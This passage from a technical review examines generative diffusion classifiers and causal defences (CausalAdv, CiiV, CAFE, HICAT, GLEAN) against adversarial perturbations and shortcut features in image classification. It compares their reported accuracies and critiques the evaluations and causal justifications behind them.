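$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta, t}\Big[\|h_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \eta\|_2^2\Big]$$

To label a picture, the classifier adds noise to it many times and measures its error in removing the noise with each possible label, using the same noisy copies for every label. If all labels are equally common, it chooses the label with the lowest average error. For example, it chooses "cow" over "camel" if its average error is lower with the label "cow".

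Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested diffusion classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The plain diffusion classifier had a robust accuracy of 35.94%. Their version first adjusts the image to make it more likely under the diffusion model, then classifies the result. It reached 75.67% without adversarial training, slightly above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

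The comparison is not exact, because it comes from 512 test images, which leaves a margin of error of nearly four points either way. More than half of the robust accuracy depends on the adjustment, which resembles an older defence called purification, in which a diffusion model cleans the image before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks can evade purification. They attacked their own method using exact gradients, but only with a single adjustment step. Gradients through several steps take a lot of computation, so the full method has not been tested in the same way.

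A follow-up paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), addresses the worry about stronger future attacks by proving that a diffusion classifier's output can't change faster than a certain rate as the image changes. A version that classifies images with added noise gives tighter guarantees. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues proved that more than 80% of images keep their correct label under any perturbation with a total length below 0.25, and more than 70% under any with a length below 0.5. No future attack can reduce these figures, but changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7, so the proof doesn't confirm the 75.67%.

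### Shortcuts in generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested diffusion classifiers on misleading correlations instead of attacks. They trained each model on the benchmark's own images, with no labels for the misleading features, and chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data. The benchmarks were Waterbirds; CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men; Camelyon, with slides of cells from a new hospital; and FMoW, with satellite images from later years and different regions. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the worst group, in the new conditions, or both.

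| | Ordinary training: familiar | Ordinary training: shifted | Best other discriminative method: shifted | Diffusion classifier: familiar | Diffusion classifier: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

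The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the baselines are weak. In Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, ordinary training was more than twice as accurate on the worst group as it is here, and last-layer retraining with group labels did better than the diffusion classifier does here. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all their classifiers from scratch so that pretraining wouldn't give some of them an advantage, but their diffusion model used a pretrained network to compress the images. When they replaced that network with a simple compression fitted to each benchmark, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice their figure for ordinary training. On Camelyon, the replacement raised accuracy on the new hospital to 93.8%.

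The diffusion classifiers showed effective robustness on CelebA but not on Waterbirds or FMoW. On those two datasets, they were more accurate than the discriminative classifiers on both familiar and shifted images, but the relation between the two accuracies was the same.

Li, Kumar and Pathak think the advantage comes from the training objective. Once an ordinary discriminative network confidently classifies most waterbirds from the water, its loss on those pictures is almost zero, so further training does little to teach it about the birds. A generative model is trained to model the entire picture, so it keeps learning from every example. They measured this on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. As training went on, the learning signal from typical examples vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

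Two language models with identical designs and sizes were compared on the same benchmark. The generative one had higher worst-group accuracy (61.4% versus 35.7%) but lower accuracy on familiar data (79.8% versus 91.4%), so model size alone can't explain the difference. The image models did differ in size, with 395 million weights in the diffusion model and 26 million in a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds.

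### When the advantage reverses

A classifier that models the whole image still has to give some weight to the bird and some to the water. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this weighting with artificial data and two simple linear methods. The core feature averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The spurious feature is $+B$ or $-B$, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Another 1,024 features are noise. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which models each label's features as a normal distribution, and the discriminative method is logistic regression.

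When $\sigma$ was 0.15, the generative method gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until trained on thousands. When $\sigma$ was 0.6, the generative method was consistently worse on both familiar and shifted data.

The reversal comes from how the generative method weights features. With unlimited data, it weights each feature by its average shift divided by its variance. For the core feature this is $1/\sigma^2$, or about 44 when $\sigma$ is 0.15 and 2.8 when it is 0.6. The spurious feature has an average shift of $0.8B$ and a variance of $0.36B^2$, so it adds or subtracts about 2.2 whatever the value of $B$. When the spurious feature is wrong, a typical example scores 44 − 2.2 at $\sigma = 0.15$, and the label stays correct. At $\sigma = 0.6$ it scores 2.8 − 2.2, and noise in the core feature often flips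 the label. The correct contribution for a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time is about 1.1, half what the generative method gives it. The method exaggerates the contribution because it treats the feature as normally distributed, when it takes only two values.

Generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a category. This helps when the core feature is consistent, as when all the birds in a category have the same shape. If the birds' appearance varies a lot but the water behind them always looks alike, the classifier could favour the background instead.

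### Good likelihoods and good labels

A more general objection to generative classifiers is that a model can predict images very well and still be bad at telling categories apart, because training for likelihood rewards it very little for distinguishing them. The label contains little information compared with the image. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 needs 3 bits for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, or 9,216 bits in total. Knowing which of ten categories the image belongs to can save at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits on average. A model that ignored the label would therefore need less than 0.04% more bits, and could more than make up for that by modelling textures slightly better.

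Experiments support this. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma report that PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model than their own, classified only 72.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Chen and colleagues describe two diffusion models with nearly the same denoising loss and image quality, one of which had an accuracy of only 60%. They also measured a robust accuracy of 0% for an earlier generative classifier related to diffusion models.

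A generative classifier can label images accurately even if the images it generates are poor. Suppose 99% of its generated images were replaced with meaningless noise, in the same way for every category. The noise would add the same amount to $p(x \mid y)$ for each label, so the ranking of equally common labels wouldn't change. In practice, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that a diffusion classifier for CelebA reached 90% accuracy while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. Within a single training run, though, lower denoising loss went with higher accuracy. The loss can show whether a particular model is improving, but accuracy and resistance to attacks still need to be tested directly.

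### The cost of scoring every label

An ordinary network labels a picture in one pass. For their two-category benchmarks, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 noisy copies of each picture and tried both labels on every copy, which takes 200 passes. The same procedure with ImageNet's thousand categories would take 100,000 passes. They call the amount of computation needed to use these classifiers impractically high, although training one takes only two or three days on a single graphics processor.

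Some of this computation can be avoided, for example by dropping unlikely labels early. But Chen and colleagues report that diffusion classifiers still take 9.76 or 1.43 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, depending on the version, compared with 0.01 seconds for a conventional network. Thorough attacks also require a lot of computation, since each step of PGD needs gradients through all these passes. A high robust accuracy may therefore partly reflect the attackers' limited computing resources.

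Other researchers use diffusion models without scoring every label. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of an unchanged diffusion model. This gives some robustness with little computation, but both clean and robust accuracy remain below those of the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses adversarial training, with a diffusion model supplying synthetic images and guiding the features that an ordinary network learns. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the finished classifier runs as fast as any other network of its design because it no longer needs the diffusion model.

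## Causal defences against adversarial perturbations

Classifying with a generative model takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have sought causal defences that keep an ordinary network and change only its training. Most of these defences add a term to the adversarial training loss. Measuring the term's effect requires comparing each network with the same network trained without it.

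### CausalAdv's extra term

CausalAdv is the defence that Zhang, Gong and colleagues built on their graph of content, style and perturbation. They argue that an attack changes how style predicts the label once the image is known. With $X$ for the clean image, $\tilde{X}$ for the attacked one and $s$ for a style, they want weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$d\big(P(Y \mid X), P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde{X})\big) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y \mid X, s), P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde{X}, s)\big)$$

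where $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. The first term is small if images predict labels in the same way before and after the attack. The second is small if the same holds for image and style together.

These distributions are unknown, so the method replaces each distance with the errors of a classifier on clean and attacked images. If one classifier predicts both well, the two distributions can't be far apart. The training loss becomes

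$$L\big(Y, h(\tilde{X})\big) + \gamma L\big(Y, h(X)\big) + \lambda \Big[ L\big(Y, q(s(\tilde{X}))\big) + \beta L\big(Y, q(s(X))\big) \Big]$$

Here $h$ is the main classifier, and $q$ is a second one that predicts the label from an estimate of the style, $s(\cdot)$. The two share most of their layers. Setting $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to zero leaves only the loss on attacked images, which is the loss used in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. A second version of CausalAdv replaces the label in the first term with the network's prediction for the clean image and reduces to TRADES when $\lambda$ is zero.

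No dataset records the style of each image, so the method estimates it from the network itself:

1. It takes the last layer of internal values, from which $h$ computes its scores.
2. It treats the directions that $h$ ignores as style. If the internal values have a normal distribution, one can choose these directions to be independent of the scores, as the graph requires. A ResNet-18 has 512 such values and CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so at least 502 directions count as style.
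3. It assumes that styles vary around this estimate $\mu$ with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

If $q$ is linear, with weights $w_j$ for category $j$, there is no need to draw the noise. The average loss for label $y$ is at most

$$\log \sum_j \exp\Big( (w_j - w_y)^\top \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \|w_j - w_y\|^2 \Big)$$

The squared term raises the wrong category's score when the loss is computed. With two categories, $\sigma = 1$ and weight vectors a distance of 2 apart, it adds 2 to that score. If the correct category led by 2 before the addition, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 prediction, instead of 0.13.

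In effect, the extra term trains a second classifier on whatever the first one doesn't use. Zhang, Gong and colleagues blame the vulnerability on networks that rely on style, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that trains the shared layers to make style a better predictor of the label, as long as the prediction holds under attack. Their main ResNet-18 results also come from a version in which $q$ is a small neural network, so the formula for the linear case doesn't apply to them. With a linear $q$, accuracy under PGD was 53.36%, compared with 54.44% for the neural network version and 51.92% for plain adversarial training.

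### CausalAdv's results

CausalAdv was tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using WRN-34-10, a wide network common in this research. One version reached 51.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.58% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, and another reached 54.09%, compared with 52.46% for TRADES. Hypersphere embedding, another addition to adversarial training but one without a causal model, reached 53.74%, only about a third of a point below the better version of CausalAdv.

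The gain can come with lower clean accuracy. In the ResNet-18 tests, the first version gained 2.5 points under PGD but lost 3.1 points on clean images, falling from 83.56% to 80.42%. The TRADES version gained 0.9 points under PGD and lost only 0.2 on clean images. Raising the weight of the style term, $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 2 in the TRADES version lowered clean accuracy from 81.22% to 74.42% and took accuracy under PGD below that of TRADES itself.

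Much of the benefit appears late in training. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so their robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. The ResNet-18 trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues fell from 51.92% at its best to 46.38% at the end of training, while the CausalAdv network fell only from 54.44% to 51.82%. An ordinary regulariser (an extra loss term that limits overfitting) could have the same effect.

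Zhang, Gong and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises their full training loss, which lowered the final network's accuracy by only 0.14 points. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it by almost four points, to 48.05%, so the 20-step figures somewhat overstate the network's robustness.

### A mask as an instrument

CiiV, short for "causal intervention by instrumental variable", can work without any attacked images. It borrows a technique from economics, which *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) illustrates with David Card's study of education and earnings. Ability and family background are confounders that affect both education and earnings, so comparing the earnings of people with more and less education would be misleading. Living near a college makes further education more likely and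 is assumed to have no other effect on earnings. If people who grew up near a college earn more, education is the likely reason. Nearness to a college is called an instrument because it is unrelated to the confounders and affects the outcome only through the cause of interest.

Tang and colleagues derive their method from a linear example. Let the output be $Y = w_x X + w_c C$, where $C$ is a confounder that nobody observes, and let an instrument $R$ shift $X$ without affecting $C$. Two settings of $R$ give

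$$\frac{y_i - y_j}{x_i - x_j} = w_x$$

because the confounder's contribution cancels. Suppose $w_x = 2$, $w_c = 3$ and $C = 1$. If the instrument moves $X$ from 4 to 5, $Y$ moves from 11 to 13, and the ratio gives the correct 2. Dividing 11 by 4 would have given 2.75.

For pictures, the instrument is a mask modelled on the retina, which has more light receptors at its centre than at its edge. The method uses nine centres spread over the picture. Around each, it keeps a random selection of pixels that gets sparser with distance. Let $\alpha_r$ be the share of pixels that mask $r$ keeps, and $F(x_r)$ the network's internal features for the masked picture. Tang and colleagues assume that the causal part of the output grows in proportion to $\alpha_r$ and that the confounder's part stays constant. They add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

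$$\sum_{r_i \neq r_j} \big\| \alpha_{r_j} F(x_{r_i}) - \alpha_{r_i} F(x_{r_j}) \big\|$$

If the causal effect of the whole picture is 10 and the confounder adds 3, masks that keep 60% and 40% of the pixels give outputs of 9 and 7. The penalty is |0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 7| = 0.6. Without the confounder, the outputs would be 6 and 4, and the penalty would be zero.

### Whether the masks meet the conditions

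The program draws each mask without using the image, so the choice of mask is independent of any confounder. But the confounder's contribution cancels only if it is the same under every mask. Masks hide faint edges and textures along with everything else they cover, and Tang and colleagues themselves describe such patterns as visible under some masks and absent under others, which conflicts with the constant in their formula. The penalty would still discourage these patterns, but only because they make the features inconsistent, not because of the instrumental-variable argument.

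If the confounder's part were constant, the penalty would miss it whenever two masks keep equal shares of the picture. In a square picture, the four corner masks keep about the same share as one another, and so do the four edge masks, so 12 of the 36 pairs would be nearly useless for detecting a confounder.

The assumption about coverage rests on the intuition that an object gets easier to recognise as more of it becomes visible. Suppose a cow stands in the left corner of a pasture. Masks centred on the left and right corners keep the same number of pixels, but one shows the cow and the other shows mostly grass. The penalty still trains the network to compute similar features for both. The assumption suits the pasture better than the cow because the pasture fills the picture.

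Tang and colleagues accept part of this limit by restricting the method to fragile local patterns. They exclude meaningful ones, such as a keyboard that usually appears beside a monitor, because an attacker with a small budget can't draw a keyboard. CiiV is therefore not designed to help with a cow on a beach. They do show that CiiV changes what an attacker has to alter. In their artificial pictures of shapes and coloured blocks, attacks on a CiiV network mostly changed the shapes, not the blocks. But the attack budget was 128/255, half the brightness range, so this result provides little evidence about perturbations too small to see.

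### Random masks under attack

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CiiV alone kept 43.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as adversarial training (43.18%), and it was more accurate on clean images (86.89% against 83.94%). Combining the two raised robust accuracy to 54.21% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.35%.

These results would be impressive if the attacks were strong enough, but the defence is random. It draws new masks and randomly varies the brightness each time it processes a picture. Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an attacker facing such a defence should average the gradient over many draws. Tang and colleagues ran many checks, including unlimited budgets, targeted attacks and gradient-free attacks, but they report no attack that averages over the draws. Gradient-free attacks don't remove the difficulty, because random changes in the score can also mislead a search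 that keeps whichever changes seem to help.

An experiment in the CiiV paper itself adds to the doubt. CiiV averages several random brightness changes before it applies a mask, and the experiment varied the number of changes.

| Brightness changes averaged | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.44% | 57.25% |
| 2 | 85.84% | 48.36% |
| 3 (the standard setting) | 86.89% | 43.23% |
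| 4 | 87.71% | 40.14% |
| 5 | 88.29% | 37.87% |

Tang and colleagues think that averaging fewer changes suppresses more of the confounding patterns. But it also makes the gradients noisier, which would protect the network only from an attacker who doesn't average them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the picture and has no causal model, scored 40.10% in the same tests, so randomness could account for much of CiiV's score.

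The penalty adds some robustness beyond what the masks provide. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy, the masks and brightness changes without the penalty raised this to 18.32%, and the full method reached 23.05%. About four fifths of the measured robustness therefore came from the random alterations, and only the rest came from the penalty, which the causal derivation was meant to justify.

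### An instrument inside the network

Kim and colleagues look for an instrument among the network's internal values. They take the last convolutional layer, write $F(x)$ for its output, and use the change that an attack causes there:

$$Z = F(x + \delta) - F(x)$$

Two small networks then compete. The first learns to turn such a change into a new one that, when added to the clean features, leads the rest of the classifier to the correct label. The second distorts $Z$ to make this as hard as possible. Kim and colleagues call the first network's results causal features.

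This correction can't run on a new image, because computing $Z$ requires both the clean and the attacked copy. The researchers therefore search for a small perturbation of the clean image that makes the classifier respond as it would to the causal features. When they train a new classifier, they add a loss term that pulls its output on the attacked image towards its output on this helpfully perturbed one. They call the method CAFE.

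It is doubtful whether $Z$ is a valid instrument. A valid instrument must not affect the label directly. To check this, Kim and colleagues gave the rest of the network $Z$ alone. Accuracy was 0.0%, and they conclude that $Z$ doesn't help to predict the label. But guessing among the ten categories of CIFAR-10 would give about 10%. An accuracy of zero means that $Z$ reliably leads the network to a wrong label, so it does carry information about the correct one. This is to be expected, because the attacker computed the perturbation to avoid the correct label. When distance from a college is used as an instrument for education, it doesn't depend on people's later earnings in this way.

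The practical results are more consistent than the theory. Kim and colleagues added CAFE to five versions of adversarial training, on three networks and three datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, adding CAFE raised accuracy by 3.9 points for the method of Mądry and colleagues but only 1.0 for HELP, the strongest of the five.

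### Backgrounds that help and backgrounds that mislead

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer defence that deals with backgrounds directly. It starts from UIAT, a method that perturbs a training image to make the network more confident in the correct label, then trains the network to respond to the attacked image as it does to this helpfully perturbed one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that the helpful perturbations shift the network's attention towards the background, so their earlier method, DHAT, subtracted the scores produced by the background alone from the training target.

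They now consider this too crude. When they removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs in each ImageNet category, accuracy fell sharply for some categories but barely changed, or even rose, for others. Their new method, HICAT, subtracts a different share of the background scores for each picture:

$$z^* = z - w(x)\, z_B, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1 - b(x)}{2}$$

Here $z$ holds the scores for the helpfully perturbed image, $z_B$ those for its background, and $b(x)$ runs from −1 for a misleading background to +1 for a helpful one. To find $b$, they use a separate network's confidence in the correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, and its confidence $p(y \mid x')$ when noise replaces the object:

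$$b(x) = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}, \qquad s^+ = \max\big(0,\, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\big), \qquad s^- = \max\big(0,\, p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\xi$ is a small constant. A further network learns to predict $b$ from the picture, which saves time during training.

Despite its name, the formula measures whether the object raises or lowers confidence in the correct label. At most one of $s^+$ and $s^-$ can be above zero, so $b$ is close to +1 when the object clearly raises that confidence and close to −1 when it clearly lowers it. If a network's confidence in "cow" is 60% for a picture of a cow on a beach and 1% for the beach alone, $b$ is about +1, so HICAT treats the beach as helpful and leaves its influence in place. A value of −1 would mean that the network is more confident in "cow" when the cow is missing.

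Even so, the weights are useful. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, HICAT scored 54.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.10% for DHAT and 52.17% for UIAT, and it had the highest clean accuracy of the three. Fixing $w$ at one half for every picture lowered the score to 52.99%, and using one weight per category gave 53.73%. The standard version finds objects with heat maps from a trained classifier. Replacing these with more accurate masks from SAM, a network built to outline objects, raised robust accuracy to 56.10%.

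On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the same network design, HICAT scored 1.15 points higher than DHAT. Luo and colleagues tested attacks and corruptions such as snow, but not familiar objects against unusual backgrounds, such as cows on beaches. Their results therefore do not show whether a network that handles backgrounds this way also recognises more of those objects.

### A certified radius under changed conditions

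*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tests both failures together. Its system, GLEAN, has an encoder that turns the image into features and a final layer that classifies them. Training includes the IRM penalty, and the encoder's design guarantees that a change to the image never produces a larger change in the features. At test time, GLEAN adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the features, classifies each copy with the final layer, and returns the most common answer.

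If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and probabilities of 99% and 1%, this radius is about 0.28. It limits the total length of the perturbation, so it isn't comparable with a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

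On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, GLEAN gave correct labels with a certified radius of at least 0.25 for 53.2% of the test images, compared with 10.5% for the best of four rival methods. But the rivals had no protection against the misleading colour, and even without any perturbation none labelled more than 27.2% of the images correctly, compared with 64.3% for GLEAN. Removing the IRM penalty from GLEAN lowered its scores far more than removing the constraint on the encoder. The certificate needs that constraint, but removing it changed the scores only slightly. GLEAN's advantage therefore came mostly from ignoring colour, and little of it came from better resistance to perturbations.

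The theory connects the two kinds of robustness only loosely. Qiao and colleagues prove that images from different environments get the same label and the same certified radius if the encoder gives them the same features, which would be true of any encoder. The certificate can't guarantee that a cow in a pasture and a cow on a beach get the same features. GLEAN relies on IRM to achieve that, so it shares IRM's difficulties with the number of environments.

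### Gains over matched baselines

The table compares each of the other four methods with either the same network trained without the causal addition or the method's closest predecessor. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack.

| Method | Network | Baseline | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | WRN-34-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 49.58% → 51.56% | 1.98 |
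| CausalAdv | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 52.46% → 54.09% | 1.63 |
| CiiV with adversarial training | ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 43.18% → 54.21% | 11.03 |
| CAFE | WRN-34-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 45.6% → 49.5% | 3.9 |
| CAFE | WRN-34-10 | HELP | 50.3% → 51.3% | 1.0 |
| HICAT | WRN-28-10 | UIAT | 52.17% → 54.56% | 2.39 |
| HICAT | WRN-28-10 | DHAT | 53.10% → 54.56% | 1.46 |

Apart from CiiV, whose score may depend on the missing attack, the gains are between one and four points. Differences in ordinary training can be just as large. Two of the teams trained a WRN-34-10 by the method of Mądry and colleagues, and one got 49.58% and the other 45.6%. The first team's baseline is as robust as the second team's network with CAFE. A weak baseline also leaves more room for improvement, which may be why CAFE gained least over the strongest baseline.

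In HICAT's experiments, a WRN-28-10 scored 54.56% without extra data, 58.11% with 50,000 synthetic images and 61.32% with 200,000. The 200,000 images thus added 6.8 points, nearly three times HICAT's 2.4-point gain over UIAT without extra data. HICAT still helped when synthetic images were added, and with 50,000 of them its lead over UIAT grew to 3.5 points. None of these papers tests a causal addition with the 50 million or more images used by the leading entries on RobustBench, so it is unknown whether the gains would last at that scale.

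### What the causal label adds

Each of these methods can be described simply without causal terms. CausalAdv trains a second classifier on the features the first one doesn't use. CiiV makes a network respond consistently to randomly masked copies of a picture. CAFE and HICAT both train the network to treat an attacked image like a helpfully perturbed one. Someone could have proposed any of these as a regulariser, and the higher robust accuracy would then not be evidence for a causal graph. In several cases the causal derivation doesn't match the method: CausalAdv rewards the use of style, CAFE's instrument depends on the label, and HICAT's measure of a misleading background counts the beach behind a cow as helpful.

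One argument for the causal reading is that it helps to predict which of the countless possible regularisers will work. Some results point this way. HICAT improved when given better object outlines, as it should if separating object from background matters. Zhang, Gong and colleagues sorted test images by how much an attack changed the label predicted from style, and found that CausalAdv's advantage lay in the images with large changes.

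Stricter tests would keep the regulariser and remove only its causal ingredient. For CausalAdv, the second classifier could be trained on random directions instead of the style directions. For HICAT, the weights $w(x)$ could be shuffled between pictures, so that their average stays the same but they no longer match the backgrounds. Neither paper reports such a test. HICAT's comparison with a fixed weight comes closest, but it changes the average weight as well as removing the differences between pictures.
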